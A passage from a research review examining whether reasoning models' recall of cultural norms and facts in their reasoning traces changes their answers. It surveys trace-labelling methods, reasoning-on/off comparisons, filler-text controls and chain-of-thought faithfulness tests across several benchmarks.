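They assigned the levels with regular expressions, patterns that a program searches for in a text. For L1, the program looks for words from the list of hints that Miao and colleagues used to write the conversations. For L2, it looks for phrases such as "the user is from" followed by a country. For L3, it must also find a connecting word such as "so", "therefore" or "since" between the user's background and the choice of unit.

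This method has two advantages over Ye and colleagues' detector. Rerunning the program gives the same labels. The program also doesn't use the gold answer, so a trace that ends in the wrong unit can still reach L3. Researchers can therefore see whether the model made its mistake before or after identifying the country.

The program can miss links between the country and the unit because it recognises only certain wordings. Miao and colleagues checked 20 labels by hand, all from one model, Qwen3-VL-32B. All ten L3 labels were correct, but nine of the ten traces labelled L2 also linked the country to the unit, without the connecting words the program looks for. The L3 result is also limited evidence, since if only 74% of L3 labels were correct, a sample of ten would still be all correct about one time in twenty.

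The missed links could change the results considerably. When Miao and colleagues told Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, to work out the user's background before answering, the share of L3 traces rose from 16% to 37% and the share of L2 traces from 20% to 41%. If nine in ten of those L2 traces also belonged at L3, the actual L3 share would have risen from 34% to 74%. This is only an illustration, because the hand check covered a different model, but it suggests that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The instruction may also have raised the scores just by changing how the traces were worded, because a model that has to infer the user's background first is more likely to write "the user is from China, so".

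The scale would be difficult to use for most cultural norms. There are only a few ways to write "kilometres per hour", but a model could express the swimming taboo by mentioning water ghosts, advising people to stay away from the sea, or describing what parents tell their children. A researcher would need a separate list of phrases for every question in CulturalBench, in every language the model might reason in. L3 also doesn't require the model to state the convention or get it right. A trace would count as L3 even if the model wrote that the user is American and so the unit should be km/h.

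### Extracting facts without the gold answer

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, developed a method that comes closer to what cultural norms need. They studied factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which label represents a musician, and used Google's Gemini models to find and check the facts in each trace:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro sees only the trace and lists the concrete facts in it. Each fact has to be a full sentence that makes sense on its own. Keywords, plans and interpretations of the question don't count.
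2. Gemini-2.5-Flash removes facts that only repeat the question.
3. Gemini-2.5-Pro removes facts that give away the answer. It does this once for the gold answer and once for the answer the model gave, which may be different.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash searches the web for evidence on each remaining fact separately. It labels the fact correct, incorrect, unknown, or impossible to understand without more context.

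One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model's trace lists all ten kings. The method keeps the first nine, which are related facts, and removes the statement that Birendra was the tenth, which is the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues then called a trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was incorrect. They left out traces with no facts and traces whose facts the search could not settle. Because hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, they also compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They ran each question 100 times and used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. Hallucinated traces still ended in the correct answer less often than clean ones. Ye and colleagues ran each question only three times, which is too few for this comparison.

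This method avoids most of the faults in Ye and colleagues' detector. The extractor runs without the gold answer, so it also finds facts that support a wrong answer, and the check tests whether those facts are true. Researchers would still need to make several changes before using the method on cultural norms.

The hardest problem is removing facts that give away the answer. The related facts and the answer are separate statements in the Nepal example, but in the Ghost Festival question the norm is the answer. A statement that Chinese tradition discourages swimming during the festival reveals which option to choose, so Gemini-2.5-Pro would have to remove it, even though it is the norm the researcher wanted to study. The method might keep only the background belief that ghosts linger near water. Removal works better for questions like those in *CultureForest*, where the model has to apply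 a general norm to a particular scene. For the man greeting his cousin in Kabul, the norm about physical contact doesn't by itself reveal which option to choose.

The web search is also less reliable for checking customs than for checking encyclopedic facts. Gekhman and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Flash to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way. This rule is reasonable for an author's name or a record label, which someone has almost certainly written down. But many customs are local, and people pass them on mainly by word of mouth, so the rule would mark some true norms as false, probably most often for the cultures with the least text online.

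Hedged statements also make extraction difficult. Qwen3-32B's English trace says that "some people" might avoid haircuts during the festival. This is probably true, since in a population of more than a billion, some people are likely to do so. The unhedged claim that haircuts bring bad luck during the festival is much more doubtful. An extractor that drops the hedge therefore replaces a probably true claim with a much more doubtful one, but keeping every "some people" produces a list of norms that are nearly all true and uninformative.

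Gekhman and colleagues checked the labels of only twenty facts themselves, ten labelled correct and ten labelled incorrect, and agreed with every label.

### A procedure for cultural norms

A better procedure for cultural norms would combine parts of these methods:

1. **Extract without the gold answer.** The extractor sees the question and the trace, but not the gold answer. It copies out every statement about what people in the culture do, expect or avoid, and keeps any hedge and any mention of a place or occasion. It skips statements that only repeat the question, and groups repeated statements of the same norm together.
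2. **Label truth separately.** A judge who sees the norm, but not the question or its options, labels it true, true only of another place or occasion, false, or uncertain. Finding no evidence leads to "uncertain" rather than "false".
3. **Label relevance and the option supported.** Another judge decides whether the norm bears on the question and which option it supports or counts against, if any. This judge also notes whether the trace accepts the norm, doubts it or rejects it.
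4. **Compare a sample with native annotators.** People who know the culture label some of the norms themselves, and the researcher reports their agreement with the automatic labels and with each other.
5. **Bring in the answers last.** Only now does the researcher look at the gold answer and the model's answer. The main comparison is how often the model answers correctly when its trace contains a true norm supporting the gold answer and when it doesn't, across many runs of the same question.

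The extractor can still guess the model's answer from the trace, which often ends with an option. A researcher could cut off the ending, but many traces include a leading option much earlier. The comparison in the last step would also show only a correlation, not that the recalled norm caused the answer.

The number of labels is manageable because different runs on the same question will mostly repeat the same few norms, and annotators would need to judge each distinct norm only once. With 100 questions and 100 runs of each, a model that states three or four norms per trace would produce 30,000 to 40,000 norms, counting repeats.

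Miao and colleagues used a method that would also be useful for the native annotators. To check that their conversations made sense, they recruited people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years. Most of these annotators now live in Britain or the United States, so the task began with easy questions about the country's celebrities to remind them of it. The annotators then answered the user's question themselves. In a fifth of the conversations, the user was American, as a control.

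Overall, annotators chose the expected unit in 91% of the main conversations and 75% of the controls. These figures leave out annotators whose answers were mostly wrong, so they are somewhat inflated. Annotators for Israel got 97% of the main conversations right but only one of their ten controls, so they may have given Israeli units every time without paying attention to the user. A researcher checking norms could similarly mix in invented customs, or real ones from a neighbouring country, to catch annotators who accept anything that sounds plausible.

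### The procedure applied to the Ghost Festival traces

The table applies the first three steps to the parts of the two traces about haircuts, swimming and eating out. The truth labels are provisional because they rest on written sources for these taboos rather than on a panel of annotators.

| Trace | Recalled norm | Treatment in the trace | Option | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English | Haircuts are discouraged or unlucky during the festival | Stated four times and accepted | Supports haircut | Doubtful; documented for the first lunar month |
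| Qwen3-32B, English | Swimming could be risky if spirits are near water | Stated once, then doubted | Supports swimming | True, at least in some regions |
| Qwen3-32B, English | Some people avoid dining out so as not to attract ghosts | Stated once, then dropped | Supports dining out | Uncertain |
| x1-Qwen3-32B, Chinese | People avoid haircuts at the New Year | Accepted | Counts against haircut | True, but with a wrong explanation |
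| x1-Qwen3-32B, Chinese | Swimming is dangerous during the festival | Accepted as a common taboo | Supports swimming | True, at least in some regions |
| x1-Qwen3-32B, Chinese | Some people avoid eating outdoors or in public | Accepted, but perhaps only regional | Supports dining out | Uncertain |

The English trace also mentions taboos on getting married and moving house, which support none of the options.

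Ye and colleagues' detector would probably find the swimming norm in both traces and little else, so the two would look similar. The fuller labels distinguish them, because only the English trace has the model accepting a doubtful norm that supports a wrong option. Since the English trace already mentions swimming, telling Qwen3-32B about the swimming taboo might help less than telling it that the haircut taboo belongs to another time of year.

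Native annotators could still change these labels. If two out of five said that their own families avoid haircuts in Ghost Month, "a minority custom" would describe the norm better than "doubtful". The share of annotators who recognise a norm is therefore worth recording alongside the majority verdict.

### When only a summary of the trace is available

All these methods need the full trace, but some companies show users only a summary of it or nothing. Li and colleagues could read only the final responses of three closed models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Exploration, meaning the tentative search for ideas, made up less than 1% of that text, compared with 9% to 14% in models with open traces. The closed models may well have explored just as much in their hidden traces.

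A summary contains more than a final response, but it is likely to lose the same kind of material. A fair one-line summary of the English trace would say that the model considered several Ghost Festival taboos and settled on haircuts. It would omit the remark about swimming, the doubt that followed it and the repeated return to haircuts. A researcher who read only this summary would wrongly conclude that the model failed to recall the swimming taboo. The summary might also be in a different language from the trace.

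## Comparing answers with reasoning on and off

An experimenter can compare a model's answers with reasoning on and off even if the company hides the model's traces. The experimenter asks the same questions in both modes, preferably several times, and subtracts one score from the other. If recalling norms leads to correct answers, the score should usually be higher with reasoning on, although it could also be higher for other reasons.

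### Why the comparison needs a single model

Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated model that doesn't reason also captures differences in what the two have learned. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on traces from its own R1 model, a process called distillation. When Ye and colleagues tested two of these distilled models with reasoning on, the Qwen version scored 20 points higher than the Llama version on primary-school maths and 19 points lower on FORK. Both models were reasoning, so the gaps must have other causes, which could easily produce gaps of the same size when only one model reasons.

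Comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from is better, but the extra training can change more than the reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model that did worse on tests of everyday morality and cultural bias after it was trained to reason about maths, code and logic. It did worse in both Japanese and translated English, so the training probably weakened its social judgement in general.

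Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids these problems because the model's parameters stay the same. Turning it off doesn't guarantee that the model stops reasoning, since even without a reasoning trace it can write out its working in the answer.

### Scores on cultural questions and competition maths

The table shows the scores of the six unmodified models that Ye and colleagues ran with reasoning on and off. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs. MT-AIME is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, translated into other languages.

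| Model | CulturalBench, off → on | FORK, off → on | MT-AIME, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.76 → 70.85 | 74.64 → 73.73 | 12.89 → 21.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.50 → 78.24 | 74.46 → 73.91 | 19.33 → 29.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.76 → 81.26 | 78.26 → 81.88 | 21.83 → 33.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.60 → 89.16 | 72.83 → 78.80 | 53.00 → 85.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.58 → 38.63 | 40.04 → 55.25 | 8.33 → 25.83 |
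| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.02 → 57.19 | 37.86 → 74.09 | 2.67 → 14.44 |

The three Qwen3 models gained 2 to 3 points on CulturalBench, and their changes on FORK ranged from −0.9 to +3.6 points. Qwen3-4B's 0.9-point drop on FORK amounts to five answers out of only 552 across three runs.

As a rough estimate, if a model answers 15% of questions correctly in only one of the two modes, the standard error of the difference for a single run is about 2.9 points on FORK and 0.9 points on CulturalBench. The Qwen3 models' changes on FORK could easily be noise. Their gains on CulturalBench are two to three standard errors and similar at all three sizes, so they probably reflect a small real improvement. *CultureForest* also found only modest gains from reasoning.

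Reasoning raised scores by many more points in maths than on CulturalBench, especially for DeepSeek-V3.2 (33 points against less than 5), but the models also had more room to improve in maths. For the Qwen3 models, in order of size, reasoning removed 7%, 11% and 12% of errors on CulturalBench and 10%, 12% and 15% on MT-AIME. By this measure, it helped them almost as much with culture as with maths. It helped DeepSeek-V3.2 much more with maths, removing 70% of its errors on MT-AIME and 30% on CulturalBench, though some of the remaining CulturalBench errors may be due to disputed gold answers.

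### Models that answer badly without a trace

The distilled models gained far more than the others, with the Llama version rising 22 points on CulturalBench and 36 on FORK. These gains would be the best evidence in the table that recall matters if they came from recall, but the distilled models' scores with reasoning off are suspiciously low. They got 40% and 38% on FORK, where guessing between the two options would get about 50%.

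A model can score below chance if it often fails to choose either option, or if it consistently prefers the American custom in questions about other countries. Further evidence favours failure to choose as the explanation. When Ye and colleagues retrained the distilled models to choose their reasoning language, the scores with reasoning off rose as well. On CulturalBench, the Qwen version went from 30% to 45% and the Llama version from 35% to 51%. Yet the training examples came from the models' own output, and every example that answered a cultural question included a trace. In the remaining examples, the trace was empty and the model only named the best language to think in.

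The distilled models had probably learned to answer only after a trace, and the extra training made them better at answering without one, perhaps through the examples with empty traces. The training might also have taught them some norms, because GPT-5-mini helped to select the examples, but the Qwen3 results suggest that it taught few new ones. The same procedure changed those models' scores with reasoning off by less than 2 points. For the distilled models, the training also more than halved the gap between scores with reasoning on and off on CulturalBench, from 9 to 4 points for the Qwen version and from 22 to 10 for the Llama version.

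The distilled models did not always do much worse without a reasoning trace, however. On primary-school maths, the original Llama version scored 38% with reasoning off and 40% with it on. It may have written out the calculation in its answer, which is natural for a maths problem but not for a multiple-choice question about cultural norms. Counting the responses that contain no valid option would show how much of the gap on cultural questions comes from failures to answer.

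### Macaron's reasoning models

In *Macaron*, Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for reasoning. They designed 100 question templates and asked native speakers in 20 cultural contexts to fill them in with local details, in both English and their own language. Of the 21 models they tested, the closed reasoning models averaged 80.8%, the other closed models 74.8% and the open models 58.0%.

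These averages cover different sets of models. The 80.8% comes from three Gemini models, while the 74.8% includes weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini. Only three models appear in both modes, and their results are mixed. The overall score in the table also includes the questions in local languages.

| Model | Multiple choice in English, off → on | True/false in English, off → on | Overall, off → on |
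|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8 → 89.5 | 81.9 → 84.5 | 83.9 → 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.2 → 70.1 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.0 → 76.2 | 67.9 → 76.7 | 68.6 → 75.1 |

The average overall gain for these three is 1.5 points, compared with the 6-point difference between the two groups of closed models.

With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 10 points on multiple choice but gained almost 3 on true/false questions about the same situations. If reasoning had made it recall worse norms, both scores would probably have fallen, so a problem with how it gave its multiple-choice answers seems more likely. Elsetohy and colleagues found almost no unreadable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't give separate figures for reasoning on and off.

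The prompts also differed. Elsetohy and colleagues told models without reasoning to answer directly and give no explanation, and told reasoning models that they could think step by step.

Even if reasoning alone raised scores on *Macaron*, the gain might not come from recall, because many questions require more than knowing a custom. In one of the hardest templates, the model must count how many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding in a given culture. Models averaged 38% on it. Reasoning could help a model recall which gifts are inappropriate, or just help it keep count.

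Reasoning also has mixed effects on newer models in other kinds of tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations with individual characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when it had one worked example, and Gemma4-31B did equally well in both modes on four tasks where its scores were nearly perfect. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey, and reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points while making each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. Neither paper tests knowledge of customs, but the results are a reason not to assume that reasoning always helps newer models.

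### How reasoning helps with facts

Factual questions give a clearer picture, because researchers can test more directly whether a model has learned a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- **Encoding.** The model sees the original passage up to the missing fact and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it, with reasoning off. Success on either task counts as encoding the fact.
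- **Knowledge.** The model answers four questions without the passage. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask for the club and two for the band. The model has to succeed on all four.

Each model answered every question eight times and succeeded on a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues use "recall" to mean answering correctly about an encoded fact, whether or not the fact appears in a trace.

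The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% with reasoning off and still failed on 11–12% with it on. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded.

This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they have already learned. Deduction from related facts is a less likely explanation because the questions need only a single fact, though it could also produce the difference, since a model that hasn't encoded the answer might be missing the related facts too. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

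If recall of norms works the same way, reasoning should help a lot with customs that few texts describe. The small gains on CulturalBench and FORK don't rule this out, because those benchmarks list the options. Calderon and colleagues found that most models were worse at reverse questions, such as naming the band from the club, when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Seeing an option may therefore prompt some of the recall that would otherwise need a reasoning trace. In the Ghost Festival question, the word "swimming" could be enough for a model to recall the taboo.

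Some evidence also suggests that the result does not carry over to norms. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse in *CultureForest*'s open format, which lists no options, and its true/false answers varied more from run to run. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made models more consistent. Applying a norm to a situation may depend on more than recalling it.

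### Some reasoning and more reasoning

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They made 14 models reason for longer on three sets of factual questions and found no consistent improvement for most of the models. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote traces more than eight times as long, but its accuracy barely changed.

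But most of these comparisons are between a shorter and a longer trace. When Zhao and colleagues compared no trace, or almost none, with a short one, several models did considerably better with the short trace. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The last two columns are calculated from their figures for correct and incorrect answers.

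| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Correct when it answered, off | Correct when it answered, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 doubled its score with reasoning traces that averaged only 477 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, gained mainly because it answered more questions. It attempted 42% of them with reasoning off and 70% with it on, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted was about the same. This effect matters less on CulturalBench, where the model is supposed to choose an option every time.

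The two studies fit together if a short trace is usually enough to reach a fact that the model has learned. Once the model has found the fact, more reasoning adds little, and if it never learned the fact, no amount of reasoning will supply it. Zhao and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, and R the response it gives after reasoning. The model receives no outside information while it reasons, so

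I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model already does.

Zhao and colleagues then derive a minimum error rate for "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, where nothing in the question makes one of m possible answers more likely than another:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m.

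If the model has no information about the answer and there are 1,000 possibilities, it must be wrong at least 90% of the time. With only four options, the formula's minimum error rate is 50%, although random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the formula gives only a weak lower bound for multiple-choice questions. Cultural norms are also less arbitrary than birthdays, since a model can sometimes infer an answer from general manners, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the business deal in Nepal.

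Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. As OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one long trace, the model tentatively suggests a year, adds invented supporting details, and ends up stating the wrong year fairly confidently. Something similar may be happening when Qwen3-32B repeatedly returns to haircuts in the Ghost Festival trace.

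In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with cultural questions. They varied the maximum length of the reasoning trace in s1, a set of Qwen2.5 models further trained on 1,000 English examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning. Raising the limit increased scores on science and maths subjects by 11.5 points but substantially lowered scores on FORK. It also didn't improve scores on COPAL-ID, which tests reasoning about cause and effect in Indonesian settings.

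The s1 models nevertheless did better than the original Qwen2.5 on both cultural tests. This is consistent with a little reasoning being useful and more being useless or harmful, but the models also differ in their training. The result on FORK also comes from a single answer to each question, and from models trained to reason only on scientific and mathematical problems. It doesn't contradict Qwen3-32B's gain on FORK, because Ye and colleagues switched reasoning on, while Yong and colleagues let it run for longer.

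### What the switch changes

Turning reasoning on changes at least three things at once: how much computation the model does before answering, which norms it has stated before answering, and how it gives its answer.

A model does more computation with every token it writes, so a reasoning trace could improve the answer even if its content didn't matter. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler text can test this, because the filler keeps much of the extra computation but removes the cultural norms.

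The way a model answers can also change its score. Llama-3.1-8B got 54% on multiple choice in English when Elsetohy and colleagues scored it by the option it gave the highest probability, but 39% when it had to write its answer. The differences were smaller in *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, which compared a free-form prompt with one that enforced a reasoning format. Scores differed by about a point or less in three comparisons and by 3.3 points in the fourth.

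Recalled norms can raise or lower the score, because a model may recall a true norm in one trace and a false or irrelevant one in another. If recalled norms corrected the answers to 12% of questions and spoiled the answers to another 10%, the score would rise by only 2 points, even though recall had changed whether the answer was correct on 22% of questions. Qwen3-4B's change of less than one point on FORK could therefore mean either that recall hardly affected its answers or that it helped and harmed them about equally often.

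## Altering the reasoning to isolate the effect of recalled content

Switching reasoning on changes more than the recalled norms. To isolate the effect of those norms, an experimenter has to leave reasoning on and change the contents of the reasoning trace.

### Defining the causal effect

The causal effect of a recalled norm is the chance of a correct answer when an experimenter puts the norm into the trace, minus the chance when the experimenter takes it out, with everything else fixed:

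effect = P(Y = 1 | do(N = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(N = 0))

Y = 1 means the answer is correct, N = 1 means the trace contains the norm, and "do" means the experimenter set N instead of leaving it to the model. An effect of 0.2 means the norm raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. The effect can also be negative, for example if the haircut taboo in Qwen3-32B's English trace made the model less likely to choose swimming, the correct answer.

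Sorting a model's unaltered traces by whether they state the norm gives a different quantity, P(Y = 1 | N = 1) − P(Y = 1 | N = 0), which can be large even if stating the norm has no effect on the answer. Suppose that half of a model's traces on the Ghost Festival question open by connecting ghosts with water, and half by connecting them with bad luck. After the water opening, the model states the swimming taboo 90% of the time and answers correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it has stated the taboo. After the bad-luck opening, it states the taboo 10% of the time and answers correctly 40% of the time, again regardless of the taboo. In this invented example, traces with the taboo end in the correct answer 76% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%) and traces without it 44% of the time, a gap of 32 points even though the causal effect is zero.

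All these traces answer the same question, so comparing runs within a question doesn't remove the problem, but it does narrow down the source. Runs of one model on one prompt start out identical and differ only through randomly chosen words. Anything that makes some runs more likely both to state the norm and to answer correctly must therefore be in the text before the norm. The experimenter can make the comparison fair by keeping that text fixed and changing only what comes next.

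The definition leaves open whether the model keeps reasoning after the experimenter changes the norm. Making the model answer at once measures the effect of the statement itself, while letting it keep reasoning also includes the effect of whatever the norm leads it to write. The two results may differ a lot, because a model that keeps reasoning can restate a deleted norm or correct a false one.

### Filler in place of a trace

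Gekhman and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments of this kind on recall, though with factual rather than cultural questions. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which ask for a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times,

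pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right in 5 of 100 runs has a pass@1 of 5%, which is its ordinary accuracy, and a pass@10 of 42%. High values of k therefore show whether a model can reach an answer at all, even if it rarely does.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. This is unlikely to be because reasoning breaks questions into steps, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more with the multi-step ones.

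To test how much of the gain depended on the traces having any content, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered from this filler. The table shows its accuracy on a single try.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
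| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own trace | about 27–30% | about 55–59% |

The last row is an estimate because Gekhman and colleagues left out some of the questions. They report 27.9% for 975 of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% for 961 of those in EntityQuestions, and the ranges allow for any result on the rest. Even at the top of these ranges, filler accounts for about three fifths of the single-try gain on SimpleQA-Verified and three quarters on EntityQuestions.

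Gekhman and colleagues stress that filler never fully matches real reasoning, but they base that conclusion on pass@k up to k = 100, where rare successes count for much more than in a single try. Single tries matter more for a benchmark like CulturalBench, because a model that guesses at random among four options ten times will pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. A high pass@10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

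The gain from filler might have come from the reasoning mode rather than the extra computation, for example if the model had seen more training examples in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with a trace that contained "Let me think." only once. This kept the mode the same but added almost no computation, and the model did worse than with the repeated phrase. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its own trace, which contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search. It also answered correctly after the long filler, but not after the single phrase.

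On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Experiments that compare a trace with filler should therefore match the two in length, or the comparison will mix the effect of content with the effect of length.

Filler also doesn't stop a model from recalling things silently. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions that required recalling a fact, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. A row of dots before the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%, and the researchers could read the retrieved fact from the model's internal activity at the dots. When they copied that activity from one question into the run for another, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, so it was using what it had stored there. A comparison with filler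 can therefore measure the effect of writing a norm down, but not the effect of recalling it.

### Recalled facts without the rest of the trace

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of recalled facts by extracting them from each trace, removing those that gave away the answer, and giving the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. The control was a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The model did considerably better with the facts than with the control, and the facts alone recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. With reasoning on and the list in place of the trace, results improved further, and on EntityQuestions they matched full reasoning with far less text. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the exact differences aren't available.

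The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so some could still have hinted at the answer. When a stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above the control.

Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming and compare it to human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. Some of the effect may come from ruling out wrong answers. For the question about the tenth king of Nepal, the list named the first nine kings, and the model correctly answered Birendra. With the meaningless text, it named the seventh king, whom the list would have ruled out. Ruling out answers would also help with cultural questions, since a model that recalls that the haircut taboo belongs to the New Year can eliminate one of the Ghost Festival options.

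Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, separated recall from answering even more strictly. They trained one model to write short facts, and a second model, which they left unchanged, answered questions with those facts added to its prompt. They count a success when

M₀(q, c) ≠ a\* and M₀(q, c ∪ I) = a\*,

where M₀ is the unchanged model, q the question, c some incomplete background information, I the added facts and a\* the correct answer. Only I varies, so the added facts must be what changed the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%.

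This definition counts answers that change from wrong to right but not from right to wrong, whereas a difference in probabilities includes both. It also allows an added fact to contain the answer. Because Ying and colleagues rewarded the first model for facts that led to correct answers, its facts were probably more helpful than those a model recalls by itself.

### False facts and wrong answers

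Recalled facts may also reduce accuracy when they are false. Across all SimpleQA-Verified questions, 41.4% of Gekhman and colleagues' traces with no false facts ended in the correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with false facts. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

To account for question difficulty, the researchers plotted each question's accuracy with hallucinated traces against its accuracy with clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be about 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so much of the original gap probably came from hard questions.

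Even these slopes may exaggerate the effect. The accuracy of a question's clean traces is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. Suppose clean and hallucinated traces were equally accurate, accuracy averaged 50% across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and every question had ten clean traces. The slope would be about 0.85 instead of 1. Ten was the minimum, so noise probably explains only part of the result, but the average difference in accuracy between clean and hallucinated traces within each question would have been a more reliable measure.

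A common cause within the trace could explain the remaining link between false recall and wrong answers. If a model confuses two musicians with similar names in its trace, it may state false facts about the musician and then give the wrong label. Correcting the facts but leaving the confusion would not fix the answer. The audit is therefore consistent with false recall causing errors but doesn't establish it. To establish it, researchers would have to replace a false fact with a true one in the same trace.

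Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how accuracy would change if a system kept only traces that contained facts, or only traces whose facts were all correct. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2% and 31.3%, respectively, and on EntityQuestions from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. Requiring the facts to be correct therefore added only 1.1 and 1.4 points over requiring any facts. The method also needs a web search for every fact, and such a search could often find the answer directly.

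### Cutting traces short and inserting errors

Other tests apply to any kind of question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks.

In an early-answering test, researchers cut the model's reasoning trace after each sentence, made the model answer, and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

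The table shows some of their results. The last two columns give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without → with a trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% → 71% | 12% | 21% |
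| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

Lanham and colleagues found that traces mattered least for the science questions, which depend mainly on knowledge and which the model could already answer without a trace. Qwen3-32B's scores on CulturalBench, about 79% with reasoning off and 81% with it on, look most like those for OpenBookQA, so cutting its traces might change few of its answers. This is only a rough guide, since the traces in the earlier study averaged four sentences and its model is now old. Lanham and colleagues also found no gain from filler, whereas the later studies did.

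A model can rely on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely changes its accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting the reasoning short changed many answers. The reasoning must have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong. Recalled norms might have the same effect.

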